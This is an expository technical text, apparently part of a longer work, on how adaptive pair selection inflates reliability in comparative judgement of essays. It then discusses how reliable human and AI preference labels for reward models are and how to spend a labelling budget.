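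## Choosing pairs adaptively, and how it inflates reliability

Random pairing wastes some of the judges' time. When an excellent essay is paired with a very weak one, the result is predictable, so the comparison adds little information. Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) uses earlier results to avoid such pairs. Some of the highest reliabilities reported in essay marking come from ACJ studies, but choosing pairs this way can itself raise the reported figure.

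### Pollitt's procedure

Alastair Pollitt developed adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) for a project at Goldsmiths, University of London that needed a way to assess students' design portfolios online. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021), a review by one of the project's researchers, explains that judging proceeds in rounds and each portfolio is compared at least once per round.

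1. In the first round, the software pairs portfolios at random.
2. In the next three, it pairs portfolios that have the same number of wins, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. This sorts them into five groups, with zero to four wins.
3. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results and gives each portfolio a provisional score.
4. In later rounds, it pairs portfolios with similar provisional scores, and updates the scores after each round.

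The original software was designed to pair portfolios 0.67 apart on the log-odds scale, so that the better one would win about twice as often as it lost. Judges found these pairs manageable, and each comparison still gave 90% as much information as one between evenly matched portfolios.

Pollitt hoped adaptive pairing would bring savings like those of computerised adaptive tests, which can need half as many questions as ordinary tests. The possible saving depends on how much the scripts differ in quality. If their true quality has a variance of 1.59, the realistic value from the previous section, pairs of equally good scripts would reach a given reliability with 40% fewer comparisons than random pairs. With a variance of 0.5, the saving would be only 18%. Real software would save less, because it has to estimate the scripts' quality before it can match them.

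The reported reliabilities were very high. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays on whether soft engineering is the better way to manage river floods. After three opening rounds, the software paired essays with similar provisional scores. It also kept one essay from each pair on the judge's screen for the next pair to save reading time. Each judge made about 150 comparisons, so each essay was compared roughly 12 times, and the scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.97.

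That figure implies a wide scale. Twelve comparisons give at most 12 × 0.25 = 3 units of information about an essay, so the squared standard error is at least 0.33. If that is only 3% of the observed variance, the scores have a standard deviation of at least 3.3. An essay one standard deviation above the average would then beat an average one 96% of the time. Essays on the same question may occasionally differ that much, but a method that stretches the scale would give the same result.

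### How luck stretches the scale

Suppose 160 essays are equally good and the judges choose by tossing a coin. The software pairs the essays at random for three rounds, which makes 240 comparisons. About half the essays win two or three times, and these form the top half. About 150 of the comparisons are between an essay from the top half and one from the bottom half, and the top half wins about 135 of those, or 90%. The rate is this high, even though every result is a coin toss, because the same results determine which essays are in the top half.

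If the software runs 12 more rounds and keeps pairing at random, about half of the new comparisons pair an essay from the top half with one from the bottom half. The top half wins only half of those, so the effect of its early luck soon shrinks. If the software instead pairs essays only within each half, because their provisional scores are closer, it collects no further evidence about the gap between the halves.

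| After 15 rounds of coin tosses | Random pairs throughout | Pairs within each half after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between the halves | 630 | 150 |
| Won by the top half | 60% | 90% |
| Estimated gap between the halves | 0.39 | 2.20 |
| True gap | 0 | 0 |
| Approximate SSR | 0 | 0.8 |

An essay might win its first three comparisons by luck and then six of the next twelve. With random pairs, nine wins out of 15 give it a score of about 0.4. With adaptive pairs, the same record gives about 1.3, because early luck has also inflated the scores of its later opponents. Beating them half the time therefore seems to confirm that the essay is good.

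The SSR rises because the scores spread out while the standard errors stay small. The gap between the halves adds 1.21 to the variance of the scores, but the mean squared standard error is only about 0.29. The standard error formula assumes that nobody used the results to decide which essays to compare.

Real ACJ software is less crude than this. It keeps updating the scores, so an essay can move between groups, and it still pairs essays from neighbouring groups. But it also separates essays at every level of the scale, not just into two halves.

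### Bramley's simulations and the GCSE experiment

Tom Bramley had made the same point with simulations. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. Adaptive pairing can also inflate reliability when judges can tell good work from bad. According to De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022), in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*, Bramley found that ACJ could produce a reliability estimate of 0.95 when the true reliability was 0.70.

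Pollitt objected that the simulations did not represent real assessments, so Bramley and Sylvia Vitello ran an experiment in which examiners compared 150 GCSE English essays, the same ones Benton and Gallacher later analysed. One team judged adaptively chosen pairs and a separate team judged random pairs. The first team also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pair, as a check that did not depend on adaptive selection.

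The reliabilities come from Vitello and Bramley (2017), *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. The spreads in the table come from a reanalysis by Hamilton and Tawn (2024), *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*.

| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | 20 essays, nearly all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 17 |
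| Reliability | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | – |

The adaptive study reported that error made up 3% of the variance in its scores, but the check found 18%. When Hamilton and Tawn combined all the comparisons, the standard deviation of the scores fell to 1.52. The SSR was also lower than for the adaptive comparisons alone, even though there were more than twice as many comparisons per essay. Adding comparisons should not make a scale less reliable, so the original SSR must have been too high.

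The corrected 0.82 is still higher than the 0.70 from random pairs, and some of that gain may be real. But even perfectly matched pairs would have raised 0.70 to only about 0.78, given the small difference in the number of comparisons. Something else, such as a more consistent team of judges, probably contributed. The adaptive scale correlated slightly less strongly with the principal examiner's marks than the scale from random pairs did, both for the essay the judges had compared and for a different one.

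Kimbell describes an earlier study by the International Baccalaureate in which two teams of judges separately used ACJ on the same essays about the theory of knowledge. The SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' scales correlated at only 0.64. Differences in taste between the teams may explain part of the disagreement. In two mathematics studies with the same software, the SSR was about 0.9 and the teams' scales correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so adaptive pairing does not always make the SSR badly misleading.

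### Where the bias arises

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same estimates from the same comparisons and results, whether software chose the pairs adaptively or at random. Hamilton and Tawn split the probability of the data into two parts, one for the results of the comparisons and one for the choice of which essays to compare. Given the earlier results, the software's choice does not depend on the true scores, so the second part does not affect which scores fit best.

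The bias arises because adaptive pairing makes some sets of results more likely than others. Hamilton and Tawn compare this to counting successes under different stopping rules. If you toss a fair coin ten times, the share of heads averages 50%. If you toss it until the first head, the share averages 69%, because half the time you stop after one toss with 100% heads. The share is calculated the same way, but in the second case the results determine when you stop collecting data. In ACJ, the pairing rule tends to produce sets of comparisons in which lucky essays have beaten other highly rated essays and have seldom been compared with the rest.

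One response is to correct the estimates, which software often does by adding a small penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. But in the adaptive GCSE study, the default setting in a commonly used program reduced the spread only from 4.60 to 3.76. The program bases the correction on each essay's share of wins, and adaptive pairing keeps that share close to a half even for essays with extreme scores.

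Hamilton and Tawn had more success with a penalty that treats every essay as if it had won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay. This restores some of the links between distant essays that adaptive pairing leaves out. The spread fell to 1.91 with one setting and to 1.43 with a stronger one, which is within the range of 1.24 to 1.45 that various penalties gave for the combined data. But the stronger setting compressed the scores from random pairs too much, and an organiser without the combined data would not know which setting to use.

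Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap correction. The analyst treats the estimated scores as true, simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rule, and measures how much more the simulated estimates spread out than those scores. Subtracting the average error in the simulated estimates from the original scores removed nearly all the bias in simulations with 100 items and 20 Swiss rounds. The method requires the exact pairing rule, which Hamilton and Tawn could not obtain for the GCSE study, so they did not test the correction on those data.

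### Less aggressive pairing

Digital Assess, the company behind the original ACJ software, investigated the problem after the International Baccalaureate study. Its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, confirmed the inflation in simulations and recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart on the log-odds scale, instead of 0.67. They also advised users not to trust the SSR until each item had gone through 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Kimbell reports that Bramley considered a gap of 1.5 sensible and agreed that 15 rounds should then remove the bias. Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the effort.

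The information formula suggests that these pairs may be no more informative than random ones. A pair 1.5 apart gives 60% of the information of an even match, and a pair 2.5 apart gives 28%. Random pairs give about 50% on average if true quality has a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley thought realistic, and about 65% if the standard deviation is 1.26 (a variance of 1.59). A gap of 1.5 is slightly better than random pairing in the first case and slightly worse in the second, while a gap of 2.5 is worse in both. Provisional scores often exaggerate the true gap, so the pairs may be somewhat more informative than these figures suggest. Even so, they lose much of the information advantage that was the original reason for matching essays.

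De Vrindt and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulations based on two sets of about 150 essays. With an adaptive method that included some randomness, the SSR after ten comparisons per essay was 25% above the true reliability in one set and 52% above it in the other, where the essays differed less in quality. The bias became negligible after about 20 comparisons per essay. Adaptive pairing raised the true reliability by only 0.02 or 0.03 over random pairing.

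### Better starting points and stopping rules

De Vrindt and colleagues tried to improve the opening rounds by first pairing essays with similar content, which their method represents as a list of numbers for each essay. As results accumulate, the method gradually switches to matching by provisional score. Early luck has less influence because the first pairs depend on the texts rather than on earlier results. They tested the method with simulated judgements on two sets of essays. In one set, it reached a true reliability of 0.80 with 14 comparisons per essay, a modest improvement on the 16 needed with random pairs, and its SSR was less biased. In the other set, it also needed fewer comparisons, but the bias lasted longer than with random pairs.

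A more thorough solution is to match new essays against old ones whose scores are already fixed. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, point out that computerised adaptive tests avoid the problem because testing organisations establish the difficulty of each question in advance, with other students. A lucky answer may lead to a harder question, but it does not change how hard that question is. In ACJ, both essays in a pair have uncertain scores that depend on earlier results.

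Their method first builds a reference set with ordinary, non-adaptive comparisons. Judges then compare each new essay with an average essay from the set, followed by reference essays close to its provisional score. In a real assessment and a simulation, this needed fewer comparisons than the usual method without stretching the scale or making the scores less accurate. It seems the most convincing of the remedies because it removes the feedback between uncertain scores. It suits an exam board that sets a similar task every year better than a teacher with one class, who would have to build the reference set first.

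Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, changed when judging stops. Their software keeps comparing an essay until the standard error of its score falls below a chosen limit. The table gives their average results for simulated sets of 250 to 1,000 essays.

| Limit on the standard error | Comparisons per essay | True reliability | SSR |
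|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30–31 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.35 | 39 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 51–53 | 0.92 | 0.91–0.92 |

The SSR was no longer too high, but mostly because the rule requires a lot of data. A standard error of 0.40 requires 6.25 units of information, which takes at least 25 comparisons even if every pair is perfectly matched. The inflation would have largely disappeared by then anyway, according to De Vrindt and colleagues' simulations. The formula for random pairs in the previous section implies that adaptive pairing saved roughly 12% to 16% of the comparisons here. In a trial with 50 real essays, reaching the 0.40 limit for 46 of them took about 34 hours of judging.

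### What the vendors say

RM, which sells the ACJ platform RM Compare, bought the original algorithm and adopted the wider gap, according to Kimbell. Its articles are marketing as well as guidance. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* tells customers they can trust the results, and cites a 2025 study of spoken language by Wang and Zheng. In that study, SSR values of at least 0.90 came with strong split-half reliability and close agreement with traditional scores.

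The agreement with traditional scores is useful evidence, but split-half reliability is weaker evidence if the analyst divides the judges only after an adaptive session has ended. In the coin-toss example, the software used every judge's results to form the top and bottom halves, so within any random group of judges the top half won about 90% of its early comparisons with the bottom half. Two groups of coin-tossing judges would therefore produce scales that correlate at about 0.7. A proper check needs two teams whose pairs the software chooses separately, as in the International Baccalaureate study.

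In a later article, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, RM Compare accepts that the inflation was real and says it has since fixed the problem. It advises customers to plan for about ten comparisons per item, aim for an SSR of 0.8 when the results matter, and continue only if the scale has not reached that target. The advice draws on a 2025 meta-analysis whose findings match those of Kinnear and colleagues. But ten is fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds the original developer's researchers recommended before trusting the SSR at all. Stopping as soon as the SSR passes a target also makes the final SSR more likely to be an overestimate.

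Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system because of the inflation. Buckley and Kimbell (2026), in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, still describe the evidence for ACJ's reliability as strong, but they propose an open platform, OpenACJ, that would let researchers change how the system presents choices and record how judges make them. If such a platform also published its pairing rules, analysts could apply the bootstrap correction to real assessments.

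### A random test set for reward models

Developers can similarly use a partly trained reward model to find pairs of answers that it scores about equally, and then have those pairs labeled. Because a reward model doesn't estimate each answer's score separately, a lucky run of results affects the weight it gives to some feature, such as length, rather than the score of a single answer.

Suppose early labels happen to favour long answers, although people are indifferent to length. The model gives a long answer a 90% chance of beating an equally good short one. If the developer collects labels only for pairs the model rates as close, most will compare answers of similar length. These pairs split about evenly, as the model predicted, so its probabilities appear accurate. But the model is still wrong about equally good answers of different lengths, which the developer no longer labels.

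Accuracy on the selected pairs can also understate how good a model is. Judges often disagree about close pairs, so even a perfect model would predict many of their choices incorrectly. Either way, this accuracy does not measure how well the model performs on ordinary answers.

Developers can still use adaptive selection for training data because, as Hamilton and Tawn's analysis implies, the usual loss is still a legitimate way to fit the model to pairs chosen from earlier results. But they can't use data selected with a model's own estimates to show that those estimates are reliable. For that, they need a separate test set, with prompts drawn at random from those the model will face and pairs of answers drawn at random for each prompt, without reference to the model's scores. People should label these pairs separately, and developers should not use the results for training or for choosing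 what to label next.

Such a test set doesn't need to be large. An accuracy of 75%, measured on one pair from each of 1,000 prompts, has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the developer repeatedly checks the accuracy to decide when to stop collecting labels, luck can influence that decision too, so the final figure should come from a fresh random sample.

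## How reliable the labels behind reward models are

Even a randomly drawn test set is labelled by people who often disagree. Two labellers comparing the same pair of answers typically agree about 70% to 80% of the time. They may disagree through carelessness, because the answers are nearly equal or because their tastes differ, and collecting more labels helps in only some of these cases.

### What the agreement figures compare

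An agreement rate means little without the rate that guessing would produce. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. For the two-way choices in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), chance agreement was 50%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, puts such figures on one scale, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

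κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table also includes InstructGPT's labellers and three later sources. *RMB* (2024) is a benchmark for reward models, and *TaP* (2025) describes a way to generate preference data automatically. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used data set from Anthropic. The κ values follow from the percentages, assuming that guesses would spread evenly over the options.

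| Source | Who agreed, and on what | Agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers, most cheerful of four texts | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers, best of four summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two of the researchers, same tasks | 61–62% | 25% | 0.48–0.49 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labellers, summaries | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
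| InstructGPT | Two labellers who supplied training data | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two labellers who did not | 77% | 50% | 0.55 |
| *RMB* | Annotators, more helpful answer | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| *RMB* | Annotators, less harmful answer | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Wu | A researcher and an HH-RLHF label | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Wu | A participant and an HH-RLHF label | 56% | 50% | 0.12 |
| *TaP* | Two people | almost 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
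| *TaP* | Two AI annotators | over 90% | 50% | 0.8 |

After the correction, the 2019 researchers agreed with each other about as well as later labellers did on two-way choices. It is less clear how well they agreed with their own labellers. The main text of their paper gives 38% and 46%, but the appendix lists those figures as agreement between two labellers, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between a researcher and a labeller.

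Chance agreement rises when one label dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources. But they called 86% of the answers fully supported, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time, and κ is only 0.35 to 0.4. *PairPref* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgements, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance. Showing two answers in random order largely avoids this problem.

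Ties can also confuse the comparison between percentage agreement and κ. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges against people's choices on MT-Bench. The judges matched people 79% to 85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, but that seems to be only part of the explanation, because 85% agreement on evenly split two-way choices corresponds to a κ of 0.70. The percentages also leave out pairs that people called ties, which κ apparently includes.

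### From agreement to accuracy and bits

Labellers who agree 73% of the time are usually right more often than that, because either of them can cause a disagreement. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability q, where "better" means the answer most people would choose. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

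q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, q is 84%. A label that was always right would hold one bit about which answer is better. A label with accuracy q holds

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, which comes to 0.36 here.

| Agreement | Accuracy of one label | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 65% | 77% | 0.23 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

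Real pairs vary in difficulty, and very different mixes of easy and hard pairs can produce the same 73%. In the most extreme mix, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest.

| Mixture of pairs, all with 73% agreement | Average accuracy | Bits, if one can't tell easy pairs from hard ones | Bits, if one can |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 84% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A third each at 95%, 86% and 60% accuracy | 80% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
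| 46% certain, 54% coin tosses | 73% | 0.16 | 0.46 |

An agreement rate therefore only narrows the average accuracy to a range, here 73% to 84%. The value for a reward model should fall between the last two columns, because the texts let it partly learn which pairs are close.

Some pairs are clearly harder to judge than others. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the closest pairs, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for redrawing scientific figures, reports that an AI judge matched people's choices on 65% of pairs from the same system set-up and 75% of pairs from different ones. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), where researchers built pairs with an intended winner and highlighted the differences, 93% of individual choices went to that winner. High agreement may therefore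 mean only that the pairs were easy. Clearer instructions can also raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the share of comparisons with no disagreement among three annotators rose from 63% to 75% after the team revised its guidelines.

A reward model can predict people's choices more often than people agree with each other, because it adds no momentary errors of its own. InstructGPT's reward model was 72.4% accurate, which is almost exactly the rate at which its labellers agreed, but the best possible model could have scored anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on the mixture of pairs.

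### Which measures carry over from essay marking

Examiners compare each essay ten or more times, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* usually collected one label per pair. The MultiPref data set is unusual in having four labels on each of 10,461 pairs, so *ResponseRank* drew one of the four at random to imitate normal practice.

If each answer had its own score, estimating it from a single comparison would give a standard error of at least 2 on the log-odds scale. With the spread of quality found in students' essays (a variance of 1.59), the reliability would be no more than 0.28. An exam board could not use such scores, but a reward model pools evidence across answers. Suppose 10,000 labelled pairs each contain one answer that cites a source and one that does not. If the labels are independent, the share of pairs in which the answer with a source wins has a standard error of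 at most half a percentage point, however noisy each label is.

Scale separation reliability doesn't apply to reward models, because it describes the separate scores of particular items. Agreement between labellers on the same pair and the consistency of one labeller over time still apply. To adapt split-halves reliability, the developer would train one reward model on the labels from each half of the labellers and correlate the two models' scores on new answers.

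Averages can be very reliable even when single labels are noisy. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split the judgements in half at random and estimated the preferences from each half, which gave a reliability of about 0.97. But it split by judgement rather than by annotator, so one person's judgements could fall in both halves, and that person's tastes would then count as agreement.

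### Noise and lasting disagreement

Two labellers may disagree because they want different things or because one of them would choose differently on another day. Researchers can separate these causes only by asking the same people about the same pairs again, which they rarely do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their judgments of chatbot answers. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of their own pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". Chance agreement was somewhat below 50%, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. With so few pairs, the overall rate has a standard error of at least five percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight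 preferences could be due to luck.

Raters can be much more consistent when the criteria are explicit. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters followed written rules for choosing the better of two sets of annotations and were 90.5% consistent with themselves.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured both kinds of disagreement on the same task in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Fourteen people chose between pairs of translations, with 100 pairs shown twice. Krippendorff's alpha (α), which like κ is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.51 between a person's first and second choices and 0.24 between different people.

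If we treat α as a share of the variance in people's choices, about 24% came from a view that everyone shared, 27% from each person's lasting tastes and 49% from noise. Asking one person repeatedly removes only the noise, so even after unlimited repeats, the shared view would make up 0.24/0.51, or 47%, of the variance in that person's average choices. Averaging one answer from each of three people would give a slightly higher share, 49%. The split is rough because some people were much more consistent than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ratings of how alike two answers are. Each annotator's ratings were stable when they saw a pair again, but α between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity.

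A reward model with a single score per answer can't represent lasting disagreement. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a concise answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. Two random labellers would agree only 52% of the time, which looks like noise, although nobody has made a mistake. More labels would measure the split more precisely, but the model would still rank the answers wrongly for 40% of people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether disagreement in preference data is noise or signal.

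Asking labellers to explain their choices may not expose weak preferences. Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, then asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a firm preference, although the experiment didn't measure how often people would change their minds if asked again.

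### What repeated labels buy when errors are independent

If all pairs are equally hard and labels are 84% accurate, the majority of three independent labels is right 93% of the time, and the majority of five is right 97% of the time. Three labels together carry 0.71 bit of information, about twice as much as one. On a hard pair, where 60% of people choose the better answer, the majority of five labels is right only 68% of the time.

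*Learning to summarize from human feedback* offers a small test of this arithmetic. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have reached 78% if all pairs were equally hard, or about 76% with the mixture of 95%, 86% and 60% pairs. We can't tell from the data which case is right, but the gain is about what we would expect if errors were largely independent.

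*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared preference ratings for text and speech, and found that moderate reliability requires about three times as many ratings as usual and good reliability nine times as many. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same multiples for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 if two people's ratings correlate at 0.25.

More data can also compensate for random errors, even without repeated labels. If a fraction ε of labels (less than half) flip at random, an answer that would have won with probability p wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This moves every pair closer to 50:50 but doesn't change which answer is more likely to win. For evenly matched pairs, the information per label falls by a factor of (1 − 2ε)², so if 10% of labels flip, it takes about 1.6 times as many to get the same information.

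Wu tested this by corrupting labels before training reward models. Flipping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily as the share of flipped labels rose. The gap had halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A correctly fitted Bradley–Terry model should produce smaller gaps from noisier labels, although the paper treats the shrinkage as damage that accuracy doesn't measure. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-gap pairs is a systematic error because it reverses the evidence about every subtle difference.

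### Errors that labellers share

Suppose two answers are equally useful, but labellers share a preference for length, so each chooses the longer one 60% of the time. The majority of 101 labellers will then choose the longer answer 98% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human judgements, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Copying is an easy way to avoid errors, and the instructions did not penalise it. Some labellers also seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, so more labels from the same people may have reinforced the copying.

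Repeated calls to one AI judge are the clearest case of shared error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of similar quality 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. About 30% of pairs got the same verdict every time, while for 28% of pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Some of this variation came from the order of the two answers, which was randomized. On average, it took 11 calls for the majority to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time. But the 50-call verdict is only the answer that one judge gives most often. The two models agreed with each other on 76% of pairs, and rewording the instructions changed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested.

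Other measurements of AI judges' consistency range widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench cases. Norman and colleagues found test–retest reliability above 0.95 for some judges at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness in a model's output. Two of those judges were also badly biased towards one position in the order of answers, and one favoured it 69% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders removes that error. None of the 21 judges' verdicts correlated with answer length at more than about 0.01, so bias towards longer answers seems less common than it was, although the test used only one set of instructions.

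Developers often use several different AI judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error rate is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to preference data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, mainly tested whether judges could tell if one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) concerns product data for online shops. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.

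| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

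Kohli also obtained 2.0 for the nine judges on a preference task, and between 4.0 and 5.8 for panels of people on the sentence tasks. The agreement of over 90% between *TaP*'s AI annotators may therefore partly reflect shared mistakes.

The correlation of 0.56 between the leading models' errors is probably too high. Those models matched the benchmark's labels about 92% of the time, so mistakes in the labels could account for many of their apparent errors. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the apparent errors would correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges already made so many errors that a few more would hardly affect it.

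Independent judges also add little if they are inaccurate. The mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Shared errors matter most when developers calculate the uncertainty of a result. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open-weight judges significantly preferred the correct answers. When they treated the 1,000 votes in each set as independent, the result was significant in 79% of the sets. This fell to 52% when they counted each pair as one observation, which allows for any correlation between the judges' votes on it.

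## Spending a labelling budget

A labelling budget mostly pays for people's time, so the best format is the one that provides the most information per minute of judging.

### Information per answer and per hour

Reading usually takes up most of a labeller's time. When answers are close in quality, a ranking of four carries as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons under the Plackett–Luce formula, or 0.96 comparisons per answer read. A separate pair provides 0.5, because the labeller reads two answers to make one choice.

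Sorting takes time too. A labeller needs at least log2(K!) two-way decisions on average to put K answers in order, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. The next table assumes that a prompt takes half a minute to read and an answer takes one minute. It also assumes that a quick decision takes half a minute and a slow one, for which the labeller has to reread parts of the answers, takes two minutes.

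| Task | Equivalent comparisons | Per answer read | Per hour, quick decisions | Per hour, slow decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 13 |
| Best of 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 15 | 9 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 33 | 17 |
| Ranking of 4 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 34 | 17 |
| Ranking of 7 | 8.8 | 1.26 | 39 | 16 |
| Ranking of 9 | 12.3 | 1.37 | 40 | 16 |

With quick decisions, rankings of four provide 70% more information per hour than pairs, and rankings of nine provide twice as much. With slow decisions, rankings of four provide only about 25% more than pairs, and longer rankings are no better. Leaving aside the time spent on the prompt, a ranking of nine provides more information per hour than a ranking of four only if a decision takes no longer than reading an answer.

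Labellers are also more likely to be careless with long rankings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* assumes that choices become noisier as the number of options grows, and cites advice from psychologists to offer no more than seven. A tired labeller will probably still notice the best and worst answers but hurry over the rest. Suppose the middle seven answers in a ranking of nine are in random order. Even if the analyst knows this and ignores their order, the information in the ranking falls from the equivalent of 12.3 comparisons to 8.5 under the Plackett–Luce model, and from 10.9 to 6.9 under Thurstone's Case 5. An analyst who doesn't know will also underestimate the gaps between middling answers. In a ranking of four, putting the middle two in random order loses only 7% or 8% of the information. It is unclear how often labellers are careless in this way with chatbot answers.

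### Bramley's timings

The timings in Bramley's review work out at about 2.7 minutes per equivalent comparison when judges ranked ten scripts. A separate comparison took about five minutes in the examination boards' studies, but the scripts were longer. Walland and Benton's study gives a fairer comparison because its essays were all of the same kind. Ranking them took 40% less time per equivalent comparison than judging pairs, though it predicted students' other marks no better.

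In nearly all the paired-comparison studies that reported judges' views, the judges called the work difficult, tedious and repetitive, which is another reason to consider rankings. But rankings give judges more freedom in how they work. Bramley describes how some might read everything quickly and then refine the order of neighbouring scripts, while others might sort the scripts from each test separately and then merge the two lists. At the time, nobody had investigated whether these differences affect the results.

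He also reports that a judge's order for the scripts from one test within a pack often had little relation to their marks, and sometimes correlated negatively with them. When he pooled all the judges' packs, the correlation with marks was around 0.8 to 0.9. Weak correlations within a pack are unsurprising, since each pack held only five scripts from each test, but they show how little we can conclude from one ranking alone.

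### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling is a compromise between picking a favourite and giving a full ranking. The judge sees several items, usually four, and names the best and the worst. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, if A is best and D is worst among A, B, C and D, we know the result of every pair except B against C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the five known pairs carry as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, or 93% as much as a full ranking of four.

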